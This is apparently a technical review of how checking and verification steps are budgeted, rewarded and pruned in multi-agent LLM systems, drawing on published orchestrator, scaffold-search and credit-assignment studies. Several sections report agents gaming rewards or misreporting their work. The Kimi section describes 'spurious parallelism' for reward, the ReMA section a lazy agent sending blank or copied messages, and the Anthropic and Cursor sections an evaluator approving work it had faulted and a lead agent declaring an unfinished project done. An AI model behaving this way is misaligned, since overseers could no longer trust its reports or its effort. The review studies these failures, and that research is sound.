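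The evidence that checking increased is a comparison of sample workflows from early and late in training. Nielsen and colleagues also count the steps in each workflow, but they don't separate checking steps from planning or writing steps. The results therefore don't show how much checking increased or whether it reached the best level.

On average, the Conductor used three of its five steps. One explanation is that a fourth or fifth step would not have helped. Another is that two features of the format make checks less useful than they could be. The scaffold returns the output of the last step as the answer, so a final verifier that replied only "correct" would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The verifier has to repeat or rewrite the solution, and may introduce an error in doing so. The Conductor also writes the whole workflow before any model starts work, so it can't make a second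 check conditional on the first finding something. Earlier in this report, that condition kept the resource use of a pair of unreliable checks acceptable.

An extended version removes the second limitation. After a workflow finishes, the Conductor receives the result and either returns it or writes a new workflow. This raised the score on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, from 37.8% to 40.0% and the average over three benchmarks from 61.93% to 63.00%. It took less than twice as many model calls. GPT-5 did worse than expected on BigCodeBench, and the Conductor's second workflows shifted work to Claude and Gemini.

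To teach this behaviour, Nielsen and colleagues forced one second look in half the samples of each training batch. The Conductor therefore trained on second looks that it might not have chosen on its own.

### Kimi K2.5: paying an orchestrator to start subagents

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, can act as an orchestrator that starts copies of itself as subagents and runs them at the same time. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), an orchestrator trained for this tends to fall into "serial collapse", in which it does all the work itself.

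Moonshot's remedy was a reward with three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, so that it tries them often enough to learn what they can do. By itself, this term encourages a second failure, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism: the orchestrator starts many subagents to collect the reward for each one, without dividing the task meaningfully. The middle term counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the system did the whole task.

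Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. By the end, the reward depended only on the quality of the whole task, so starting a subagent increased the reward only if it improved that quality. Parallelism still rose during training, along with accuracy.

A verifier can be one of these subagents, and Kimi's announcement lists a fact checker among its examples. The two temporary terms treat a verifier like any other subagent, so both would reward the orchestrator for using one that approved everything, as long as it finished. These terms could give the orchestrator early experience with verifiers, but only $r_{\text{perf}}$ can train it to prefer good ones.

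Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents' weights fixed, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did. This avoids having to divide the credit. However, a weak verifier stays weak, and the orchestrator can respond only by wording its requests better or using the verifier less.

### How Moonshot counts steps

Moonshot limits a run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the run takes and not of how much work it does. For a run with $T$ stages,

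$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(o_t+\max_i s_{t,i}\right)$$

where $o_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $s_{t,i}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

This measure favours work that can run in parallel, and checking often can't. Suppose the orchestrator starts three workers that take 10, 12 and 20 steps. The stage uses 21 critical steps. A fourth worker that takes 15 steps adds nothing to that count, because the slowest worker still takes 20. But a verifier that needs the workers' results has to run in a later stage, where 15 steps of checking add 16 to the total that counts against the limit.

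An orchestrator can avoid some of this by having a verifier examine early results while other workers continue. But a check of the assembled answer has to wait until all the other work is done. The limit matters only when a run comes close to it. Moonshot's results do not include the share of subagents or steps used for checking, so it is unclear whether final checks suffered.

Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with subagents and 60.6% as a single agent. On WideSearch, which tests collecting information from many sources, it scored 79.0% with subagents and 72.7% without. Subagents also let it reach a given WideSearch score in a third to less than a quarter of the time. But on BrowseComp the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so the gains may come partly from extra work. According to Zhang, Moonshot has since raised the limits for the next version, Kimi K2.6,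 from 100 subagents to 300 and from 1,500 coordinated steps to 4,000.

### Orchestrators that lose reward for what they use

ToolOrchestra's reward rises with correct answers and falls with the money and time spent. This group has two other systems. ARC is the small network that Taparia and colleagues trained to pick a workflow, tools and token allowances, and *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed to work within a fixed budget.

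| System | Correct run | Wrong run | What lowers the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra | Weighted score for correctness, cost, speed and preferred tools | 0 | Dollars and elapsed time, on correct runs |
| ARC | Fixed reward | No reward for correctness | Every model call, on all runs |
| BAMAS | Fixed reward plus a bonus for unspent budget | Fixed penalty | A smaller bonus on correct runs, and a heavy penalty for exceeding the budget |

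A penalty on resource use is most likely to leave a check with too few resources when the grader misses much of the harm that the check prevents. Most training tasks in these experiments have answers that a program or a model can compare with a known solution, so their graders should catch most errors. The experiments therefore show how the penalty affects checking in the easier case, when the grader is good.

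#### ToolOrchestra's relative price

The details of a price can matter as much as its size. For each task, ToolOrchestra runs a batch of attempts and rescales every quantity to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{m-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}}$$

The cheapest attempt in the batch gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0. The reward for a correct attempt is the sum of these numbers, weighted by what the user says they care about. For example, an instruction to keep the bill low comes with a large weight on cost. A wrong attempt gets no reward, however cheap it was, so the orchestrator can't earn reward by giving up early.

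The rescaling removes the size of the price difference. Whether a check adds a tenth of a cent or a dollar, the checked attempts get 0 for cost and the others get 1, if the attempts are otherwise alike. Suppose checking raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, the weight on correctness is 1, and $w$ is the combined weight on cost and speed. In batches that contain both successes and failures, the average reward is about $0.8(1+w)$ for an unchecked attempt and 0.9 for a checked one, so checking raises the reward only if $w$ is below 0.125. In a batch where every attempt succeeds, the correctness term drops out and only cost, speed and the choice of tools count.

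With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On two other benchmarks, it beat GPT-5 by a wide margin at about 30% of the cost. Penalizing resource use therefore did not prevent good results on these tests. These results don't show how much of the saving came from fewer checks, since the orchestrator could also save money by sending easy steps to cheaper models. On one of the two other benchmarks, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps.

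ToolOrchestra also discards a batch if the rewards in it are nearly identical, because the orchestrator would learn little from it. This saves computation, but if no attempt included a check, there are still no checked attempts to compare with the unchecked ones.

#### ARC and the cost of a loop

Taparia and colleagues charge for each call to a model. Their reward is

$$R=\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\beta_s k+\beta_t\frac{n}{T_{\max}}+\eta R_{\text{tool}}$$

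where $k$ is the number of calls, $n$ the number of tokens, $T_{\max}$ the maximum number of tokens, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ a term that encourages sensible use of tools. As printed, the formula adds the token term instead of subtracting it, so the sign of $\beta_t$ determines whether tokens lower the reward. The charge for calls is unambiguous. Taparia and colleagues included costs because a policy that optimises correctness alone tends to allocate the maximum of everything.

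ARC's nine workflows include voting and a loop in which one model evaluates an answer and another improves it. A direct answer takes one call, while the loop takes up to seven. If a correct answer earns $\alpha=1$ and each call is penalized by $\beta_s=0.02$, then, ignoring the other terms, the penalty is 0.02 for a direct answer and 0.14 for a full loop. The full loop therefore earns more reward on average only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 12 percentage points.

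A second stage of training could further discourage checking. After reinforcement learning, Taparia and colleagues keep the attempts that were correct and in the top 30% by reward, and train the policy to imitate them. Because this discards failed attempts, it can favor a strategy that often fails. Suppose that, for some type of question, the direct answer is right half the time and the full loop 90% of the time. The loop is better on average, with an expected reward of 0.76 against 0.48, but a successful direct answer earns 0.98 and a successful loop only 0.86. In 50 attempts with each, the top 30 would contain all 25 direct successes and just five from the loop. The policy would then learn mainly from direct answers that happened to be right.

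That case is invented, and the second stage may do no harm in practice. ARC raised the success rate on a set of airline customer-service tasks from 9.0% to 18.0% and improved average accuracy on reasoning tasks by 31.3% over comparable models with the same budget. Those gains don't show how often it chose the voting or evaluation workflows. A simple way to look for the effect would be to count those choices before and after the second stage.

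#### BAMAS: strong critics, if it uses any

BAMAS first solves an optimisation problem to choose the strongest set of at least two models that the budget allows. A trained policy then picks one of four ways for the models to work together. In the linear arrangement, each model continues the previous one's work, and in the star arrangement they work in parallel. Neither includes a critic. The feedback arrangement pairs workers with a critic, and the planner-driven one has a planner and critics.

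BAMAS assigns models to roles by a fixed rule. Critics get the strongest models in the feedback arrangement and come second only to the planner in the planner-driven one. BAMAS therefore can't save money by giving the critic a weaker model than the workers, but its trained policy can still leave the critic out by choosing an arrangement without one.

The reward favours the linear arrangement when the budget is tight. Suppose the linear arrangement succeeds 80% of the time and uses 40% of the budget, while the feedback arrangement uses 80%. Each success earns 1 point plus half the unspent fraction of the budget, and each failure loses 1 point. The feedback arrangement must then succeed about 87.6% of the time to earn as much as the linear one. Without the bonus for unspent budget, it would earn more at any success rate above 80%.

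Yang and colleagues report that the policy favours simpler arrangements under tight budgets and adapts more to the type of task when budgets are larger. This agrees with the earlier two-component example, in which the check's best share grew with the budget. But the result can't show whether the policy cuts checking by the right amount or too much, because that depends on what the critic would have achieved with the same money.

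BAMAS has one advantage in learning about critics. Its policy trains on runs collected in advance, so a bad early result with one arrangement doesn't reduce the number of later examples of that arrangement. On three mathematics and programming benchmarks, the system matched the accuracy of existing frameworks at up to 86% lower cost.

### Length penalties and self-checking

Researchers can better measure how a penalty on resource use changes checking in reasoning models, because these models check their own work in the text they write. Many developers now train them to write less. Findings on how this affects checking differ, partly because researchers counted different things.

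*Leash* (2025) describes a training method that penalises length and adjusts the penalty as training proceeds. The use of expressions such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell by about 61%, from 9.38 to 3.62, then rose slightly to 3.69. *Leash* presents this rise as a sign that the model kept the reflection it needed, but a change of 0.07 is weak evidence for that.

Checking was better preserved in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which used GPT-4.1 mini to classify the model's reasoning behaviours at different points in training. Backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning, fell from over 30% to just above 10%, while the proportion of verification stayed stable. Words associated with self-reflection became more frequent even as answers got shorter.

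When answers get shorter, the total amount of checking falls even if its proportion stays the same. If verification makes up 20% of an answer, cutting the answer from 12,000 tokens to 6,000 reduces checking from 2,400 tokens to 1,200. Whether that leaves too little checking depends on what the model removed. If it had been confirming the same result several times, the checking might be no less effective.

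That is plausible, since most of the rechecks that Long and colleagues studied merely confirmed an earlier result. Moonshot observed something similar with a training method it calls Toggle. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget for that problem. Toggle sets the budget from the lengths of the model's earlier correct answers and applies it only once the model solves the problem often enough. The other phase has no such limit. Toggle reduced the output of the model Kimi K2 Thinking by 25–30% with a negligible effect on scores. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* says that repeated verifications decreased substantially, but gives no figure.

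*APR* (2026) argues that penalties on the length of a whole answer are too blunt. They apply equally to redundant and necessary passages, so training may remove both. Adjusting the penalty to the problem's difficulty doesn't fix this, because the answer to a hard problem can contain useless repetition and an easy problem can need an important check.

Moonshot alternates the two phases because of another side effect of training under a rigid budget. Models often kept their reasoning short when they later had more tokens, and so couldn't use them to solve harder problems. Similarly, if the check's best share grows with the budget, an orchestrator that learned the right shares for a small budget and kept them on a large one would give the check too small a share.

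Training a model to write less on some tasks can also shorten its answers on other tasks. When Moonshot trained a model with Toggle only on mathematics and programming, its answers to general science and knowledge questions also became shorter, with a marginal loss in performance. The training had not scored the model on those questions, so the model had no way to learn which checks were worth keeping when answering them.

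## Scaffolds revised by automated search and by their designers

Automated searches and human designers both revise scaffolds by repeatedly making an edit, running some tasks, and keeping the edit if the results improve. They treat a verifier like any other piece of code, so it stays if scaffolds score higher with it, or if nobody proposes removing it.

Training an orchestrator gradually changes how likely it is to run a check, and can do so separately for each kind of task. Deleting a verifier from the scaffold removes it from every run at once, and later runs give no evidence of what it would have caught, but the deletion is easy to see and undo. An optimiser that edits the scaffold can also read the record of a failed run to find out why a check missed an error, whereas reinforcement learning usually provides only a numerical reward.

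Automated searches tend to test each edit on few tasks because every test is a full agent run. Suppose a check raises the success rate from 70% to 72%, and the search runs 50 tasks once with the check and once without it. The version with the check scores higher only about 54% of the time, so a search that keeps only edits with higher scores would reject this useful check almost half the time. It would also keep a check that lowered the success rate by 2 points about 37% of the time.

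### Searches that rewrite whole scaffolds

Two early systems, ADAS and AFlow, search for programs that define entire agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own source code. Meta-Harness, from 2026, gives a language model the code, scores and full run records of every earlier scaffold and prompts it to write a better one. An optimiser that can change any part of a scaffold can rewrite or delete a checking step as easily as any other part.

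Automated search can also keep a check that suits only one model. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) took a scaffold that Meta-Harness had released for Claude Opus 4.6 and ran it with GPT-5.4 mini. When the agent declares a task complete, the scaffold shows it a checklist and requires a second call to the completion tool. GPT-5.4 mini often replied that it was done without calling the tool, so the scaffold made it keep working. Of 89 runs, 66 ended in a timeout, including 21 in which the agent had already completed the task.

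An optimiser also has to divide its effort between writing edits and testing them. *VERSE* (2026) compares two optimisers that revised a coding scaffold after reading runs of the same 110 tasks. One submitted its edits untested, including a faulty hook (a piece of code that runs automatically at a set point), and the system rejected the hook's output in 13 of 50 validation runs. The other tried its draft on a task first, and its scaffold produced no errors in 50 validation runs. MAS-Loop's judges likewise chose better after seeing a design run.

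### Vestrum: moving checks earlier

The most detailed record of a search used to decide which checks to keep comes from *Vestrum*, in which Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) revised two existing scaffolds one component at a time. The scaffolds were Claude Code and GAM, a memory system that stores what an agent has seen and retrieves it later.

In each round, a language model reads the failed runs, finds where each error began and describes the error in general terms, such as editing code before working out what it must preserve. The model then proposes a change at that point. A filter rejects changes that copy facts from the practice tasks, and the loop tests the remaining changes together. On Terminal-Bench 4 Hard, a set of software tasks, a new version also had to cost less than 1.5 times as much as ordinary Claude Code.

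The revised Claude Code passed 70.3% of the tests there, up from 63.7%, for 3% more money. GAM improved by 3.4 to 12.2 points on three memory benchmarks: AMA-Bench asks about records of agents using tools, LoCoMo asks about long conversations, and UltraHorizon makes an agent discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment. The search considered these checks on them:

| Benchmark | Check | Result during the search | Kept |
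|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Bench | Compare each note with its source when saving it | Repaired 17 of 18 notes examined | Yes |
| AMA-Bench | Recheck every finished answer against the raw files | Fixed 5 answers, broke 9 | No |
| LoCoMo | Judge claims while combining the evidence | Best of three places tried for the check | Yes |
| LoCoMo | Audit every finished answer | Improved 2 answers, worsened 6 | No |
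| UltraHorizon | Replay past observations before adopting a rule | Part of a set of changes that raised the score from 26.7 to 33.3 | Yes |

The checks that survived the search also helped in the final tests. Switching them off lowered the score from 70.8 to 64.1 on one part of UltraHorizon and from 75.1% to 73.2% on LoCoMo. The search tended to keep checks that caught an error before the agent built on it, so it did not remove checking in general.

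Dropping the two final auditors to save money was probably right for the models that the search used. Together, the auditors made 15 correct answers wrong and fixed 7 wrong ones, and even an auditor with no net effect would have added to the cost. The evidence is weak, though, because a 15-to-7 split could still be due to chance. The search also ran these auditors on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, while the final tests used Gemini 3.7 Flash, which might have audited better.

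The score may understate the LoCoMo auditor's value. Three of the six answers it made worse were correct answers that it replaced with a hedge. Hedging can be right when a question has no answer, but Parashar and colleagues excluded LoCoMo's unanswerable questions. The score therefore reflected the harm from hedging but not all of its possible benefit.

The checks an optimiser tries also depend on what it can see and edit. When Parashar and colleagues removed several parts of the loop and showed the optimiser only final outputs, it proposed checklists for auditing finished work. These gained one test on the practice tasks, at 2.1 times the usual cost. The full loop gained 16 tests and lost one, at 1.32 times the cost. GEPA, which rewrites prompts, did worse than Vestrum on all three memory benchmarks. A prompt can include an instruction to check a note before saving it, but it can't make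 the memory system enforce the check.

### Adding a verifier, with opposite results

Pan and colleagues tested individual components by starting from a basic scaffold and adding one at a time. Their verifier is a separate agent that breaks a proposed answer into claims, tests at least one important claim where it can, and returns a verdict without repairing anything. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers. The first version of the paper used GPT-5.4. A later version, which used GPT-5.4 mini, reversed the result:

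| Experiment | SWE-bench Verified, without and with verifier | OSWorld, without and with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 75.2% and 74.4% | 41.7% and 33.3% |
| Later version | 73.0% and 73.2% | 44.4% and 52.8% |

The score on OSWorld fell by 8.4 points in the first experiment and rose by 8.4 in the second, a change of only three tasks out of 36 each time. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference was one task out of 125 in the first experiment and apparently one out of 500 in the second. An automated search would have removed the verifier after the first experiment and kept it after the second, although neither experiment had enough OSWorld tasks to justify a decision.

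Pan and colleagues suggest that a verifier helps when its standard is close to the benchmark's. In one SWE-bench case, the verifier approved a patch that the benchmark rejected. In the later experiment, it also raised the number of agent calls per SWE-bench task from 1.1 to 2.3. If the goal is to pass that benchmark, removing this verifier from that scaffold looks like a sound way to reduce agent calls.

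A component that Pan and colleagues call "self-evolution" did much better, raising the SWE-bench score by 4.8 points in the first experiment and 5.8 in the second, where it added hardly any agent calls. It makes the agent attempt the task, look for signs of failure and, if it finds any, change its approach before trying again, up to five times. Part of its work is therefore checking, and a developer who looked only at the component labelled "verifier" would conclude that checking was useless on these tasks.

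### Revising the verifier along with the scaffold

If a search improves the worker but never its verifier, the verifier may stop catching the errors that remain. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revise both while leaving all model weights fixed. They designed their method, UCoE, mainly for tasks such as story writing, where no program can mark an answer right or wrong.

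UCoE's verifier is a program that combines a language model's scores on several criteria into one number. Each task goes as follows:

1. The agent writes a draft.
2. The verifier identifies the draft's weakest criterion and requests one repair.
3. The agent returns the repaired version only if the verifier scores it higher than the draft by a set margin.
4. If the repair is accepted, the agent may store a general lesson from it for later tasks.

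To choose a verifier, UCoE builds pairs of responses in which one is a copy of the other with a single fault added, such as a missing requirement, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. If $p_j$ is the fraction of pairs with fault $j$ in which the verifier prefers the better response, its score is

$$\frac{1}{4}\min_j\,(2p_j-1)$$

The score depends only on the verifier's accuracy on the kind of fault it handles worst, and is zero if that accuracy is no better than chance. A verifier that is right on 95%, 90% and 55% of three kinds of pair scores 0.025. One that is right on 75%, 75% and 70% scores 0.10, even though its average accuracy is lower.

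At set points in the sequence of tasks, UCoE proposes new verifiers, based partly on which criteria have most often been weakest. A new verifier replaces the old one only if it does better on the worst kind of fault, wins more held-out pairs than it loses against the old verifier, and isn't much worse on any kind of fault. Each pair has a known better response, so a verifier can't pass these tests just by approving more of the agent's work. But the tests cover only the kinds of fault in the pairs, so a verifier that passes can still miss others.

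With the small model Qwen3-8B, a judge preferred UCoE's responses to the same model's unaided responses 59.0% of the time, averaged over six benchmarks and counting ties as half a win. With Qwen3.8-27B, the figure was 57.2%. On three benchmarks with checkable answers, UCoE raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 36.1% to 38.5%.

In the same one-revision procedure, feedback from an ordinary fixed judge produced worse results than no feedback. Responses revised with its feedback won 48.0% and 46.9% of the comparisons, and the success rate on programming problems fell from 21.6% to 16.9%. A search choosing between that judge and no judge should remove the judge in those cases. UCoE's verifier left the programming score unchanged, so on open-ended tasks improving the verifier was better than removing it.

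Revising the verifier during the run contributed only part of the gain. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, Xu and colleagues removed one part of UCoE at a time:

| Version | Preferred to unaided responses |
|---|---|
| Full UCoE | 58.3% |
| Verifier never revised | 56.6% |
| First verifier chosen at random | 56.7% |
| No stored lessons | 56.7% |
| No repair of the current response | 50.8% |

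Most of the gain came from repairing the current response. The 1.7-point gain from revising the verifier was measured on one benchmark and may be due to chance. UCoE derived some of its criteria by comparing the larger model's responses with those of Qwen3.5-397B, which was also the final judge, so the judge may have scored the larger model's responses higher for resembling its own. This overlap doesn't affect the results with the smaller model.

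UCoE runs its verifier on every task and allows one repair, so these experiments measure the benefit of a better verifier. They don't test whether the verifier should have a larger or smaller budget.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Designers also revise scaffolds by hand, often using far fewer runs and judging the results themselves. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes a scaffold that builds a whole application from a short request. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. The first version built one feature per sprint. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what the evaluator would test. If any score then fell below its threshold, the generator had to fix the work.

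Claude was a poor evaluator at first. It identified real faults, then rated them minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt, and he repeated this several times before the verdicts seemed reasonable. An automated search that tested the evaluator before this tuning might well have removed it from the scaffold.

Rajasekaran asked both the full scaffold and a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and $9, but its game didn't respond to the controls. The full scaffold took six hours and $200, and its game was playable. This comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because it has only one run of each kind and the full scaffold also had a planner and spent about 22 times as much. The logs do record specific bugs the evaluator found, such as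 a tool for filling a rectangle that placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging.

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the scaffold. Cutting a lot at once made the results worse, and he couldn't tell which parts mattered, so he switched to removing one component at a time. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, he dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the finished build instead of each feature. He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it.

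He tested the new version by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser. The planner cost $0.46, and the rest of the $124.70 went to three rounds of building and evaluation:

| Round | Building | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.08 | $3.24 |
| 2 | $36.89 | $3.09 |
| 3 | $5.88 | $4.06 |
| Total | $113.85 | $10.39 |

Evaluation itself used about 8% of the money, but it also led to the second and third rounds of building. Without the evaluator, the run would have ended after the first build and cost about $72, so the evaluator accounted for about $53, or 43% of the total. The later rounds fixed faults that users would have noticed. After the first build, users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline, and after the second, the record button still didn't record anything.

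Rajasekaran concluded that the evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could do more alone than Opus 4.5, so the evaluator had become unnecessary for many parts of a build. This agrees with the theory that a check loses value as the worker improves, and it suggests that reducing the number of evaluations was a correct saving. However, the evidence is one designer's judgement of a few applications, and Anthropic published no scores for Opus 4.6 with and without an evaluation after each feature.

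### Cursor's integrator and its later swarm

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents at once on single projects, one of which was a web browser built from scratch. Wilson Lin of Cursor describes the system in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. An early version also had an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts between workers' changes. Cursor removed it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved and because workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

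In a fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), Lin explains that hundreds of workers had to send all their work through this one integrator. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. An integrator that took one minute per commit could handle only 60 an hour, so keeping up would take 17 in parallel. The bottleneck was therefore a reason to stop sending everything through one agent, but not necessarily to check less.

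Cursor also found that requiring every commit to be free of errors slowed the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix the same small fault. Cursor accepted a low, steady error rate instead, and Lin suggests having an agent tidy up a separate copy of the code before release. One intermediate version had no judge either, and its lead agent sometimes declared the project finished when it wasn't. Lin blames this on giving that agent too many jobs, including deciding when to stop.

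By July 2026, Cursor had brought back both of the integrator's functions in other forms. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers were in fact bad at resolving conflicts. They tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so a neutral agent now resolves the conflicts. Cursor also tried reviewers that used different models and were given different information. Some saw a worker's full record, others only its output or only the codebase. No single reviewer caught everything, but reviewers that made different mistakes worked well together.

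Lin calls review a high-return use of compute because it needs much less than the work it examines, although a check that needs little compute can still be useless. Lin suspects that the reviewers were a major reason for the better results, but Cursor hasn't published a run without them or a separate figure for their cost.

Cursor did compare the old swarm with the new one, by having both rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual without seeing the tests. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm ran into more than 70,000 conflicts in under two hours, and the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. That casts doubt on the claim in January that workers could handle conflicts themselves. But the new swarm also had its own version control system, shared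 design documents and a way to break up oversized files, so the comparison can't show how much the conflict agent or the reviewers contributed.

Cursor was probably right to remove the single integrator, given the delays it caused. It is harder to tell whether the old swarm then gave checking too few resources, because Cursor cited speed and simplicity as its reasons and published no measurement of quality before and after the removal. Test scores alone might not have shown a drop in quality. With Fable 5 planning and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 doing the work, both the old and new swarms eventually passed every SQLite test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. If reviewers helped keep the code small, an automated search guided only by those final scores would not have counted that benefit.

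## What components do to gain budget or avoid work

After an allocator divides the budget, each component can still waste its share or leave the work to others. Researchers often explain this behaviour by incentives. This applies literally when a developer trains the component on a reward, either its own or one shared by the team. For a frozen model that follows a prompt, "incentive" is only shorthand. TeamBench's verifiers gained nothing by repeating the worker's claims, so this behaviour must have come from their earlier training and their prompts.

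Some systems fall between these cases. They keep the model frozen but delete prompts that earn too little and copy those that earn a lot, so the population of prompts changes even though no single component learns. Others train a small network to bid for budget on behalf of a frozen model, so the incentive affects the bids but not the quality of the work.

### Lazy agents

When a team shares one reward, a component gets full credit for successes it did nothing to bring about. This is called free-riding. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong case of it in ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems. One agent in ReMA plans and monitors progress while another does the reasoning. Both use the same weights with different prompts, and every turn gets the same credit, based on the final answer.

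The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of the agent's messages and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero. The agent often sent blank messages or copied what the planner had written. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.0% on MATH-500 before training and 74.4% after. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%.

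Part of the cause was a detail of the training method, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares the rewards of several attempts at the same question. This version divides each turn's effect on the model by the number of turns in the run:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{T}Z_t$$

Here $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise produce and $T$ is the number of turns. Dividing by $T$ is meant to stop long runs from dominating. But if two runs begin identically and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six, training strengthens the choice that led to the short run three times as much, provided $Z_t$ is the same size in both. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the method favoured them.

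Zhang and colleagues add that training also favours the short run when both runs fail, by penalising it less. Their formula implies the opposite, since dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger. The bias towards short runs should therefore come only from successful runs.

The same arithmetic could discourage checking. If one agent questions the other's result and the result is right, the exchange adds turns without changing the reward. Training would then favour the run without the exchange, even though the developer never set a penalty for extra turns.

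Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division, rewards messages that influence what follows, and trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier attempts when they are getting in the way. Removing one part at a time gave these averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 50.0% |
| With the division by turns | 45.0% |
| Without the reward for influence | 43.6% |
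| Without restarts | 47.2% |

Some of these benchmarks are very small. On AIME 2024, the full version of Dr. MAMR solved six problems and two of the reduced versions solved four. But across seven benchmarks, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4%, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained agent.

Rewarding a verifier for influence could teach it to object too often, because an objection changes a lot in what follows whether or not it is right, while a correct approval often changes little. ReMA has no separate verifier, and the experiment didn't test this.

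### A verifier that stopped asking for evidence

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained teams that include a verifier. On search questions, the verifier decides whether the team has enough evidence, calls a search agent if it doesn't, and finally calls an agent to write the answer. When each agent had its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the team learned under ordinary GRPO never to call the search agent. Its accuracy averaged 28.0%, compared with 42.1% for a single agent trained the same way.

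The team gained nothing by avoiding searches, because its reward depended on success and searching would have raised that reward. Feng and colleagues attribute the avoidance to unstable training. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the whole group of attempts, which can be a poor standard for an agent that acts in only some of them.

Suppose six of eight attempts at a question succeed, and the search agent acts once in two of the successes and once in each of the two failures. The group's mean reward is 0.75 and its standard deviation 0.43. The search agent's steps then score +0.58 after a success and −1.73 after a failure, so training mostly discourages whatever the agent did. Dr. MAS compares the agent only with itself:

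$$A^{i,k}=\frac{R^i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $R^i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over the steps in which agent $k$ acted. In the example, these are both 0.5, and the scores become +1 and −1.

This change raised the failed team's accuracy from 28.0% to 43.8%. Using only the agent's own mean gave 39.1%, and using only its standard deviation gave 42.9%. The reported average gain on search, 15.2%, is a relative figure over four set-ups, and most of it comes from this one. The other three gained about 5% between them. On mathematics, where a verifier either accepts a solver's answer or asks for another round, average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 60.8%.

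A fault in how training updates are scaled can make a check lose its budget, even when the scoring is accurate and includes no penalty for using the check. Someone who looked only at the trained team might conclude that searching was not worthwhile.

### Crediting one component

Per-agent normalisation changes the scale of the credit, but each agent still shares in successes it did not cause. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides credit by contribution:

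$$\phi_m=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{m\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{m\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the full team and $v(S)$ is what the smaller team $S$ would achieve. The formula averages the improvement from adding component $m$ over every order in which the components could be added. Six components form 64 possible teams, and evaluating them all in every training run is impractical.

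*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training a planner and its workers. SHARP estimates each worker's credit by masking that worker's contribution, leaving the rest of the run unchanged, and measuring the change in whether the answer is right. The planner's credit depends on the average positive credit of its workers.

SHARP averaged 32.6% on four research benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for the best similar system without individual credit. The share of subagents that made the result worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that improved it rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. About 83% still made no difference after training. On one benchmark, crediting only the planner added 0.6 points and crediting only the workers added 1.0, while crediting both added 3.8.

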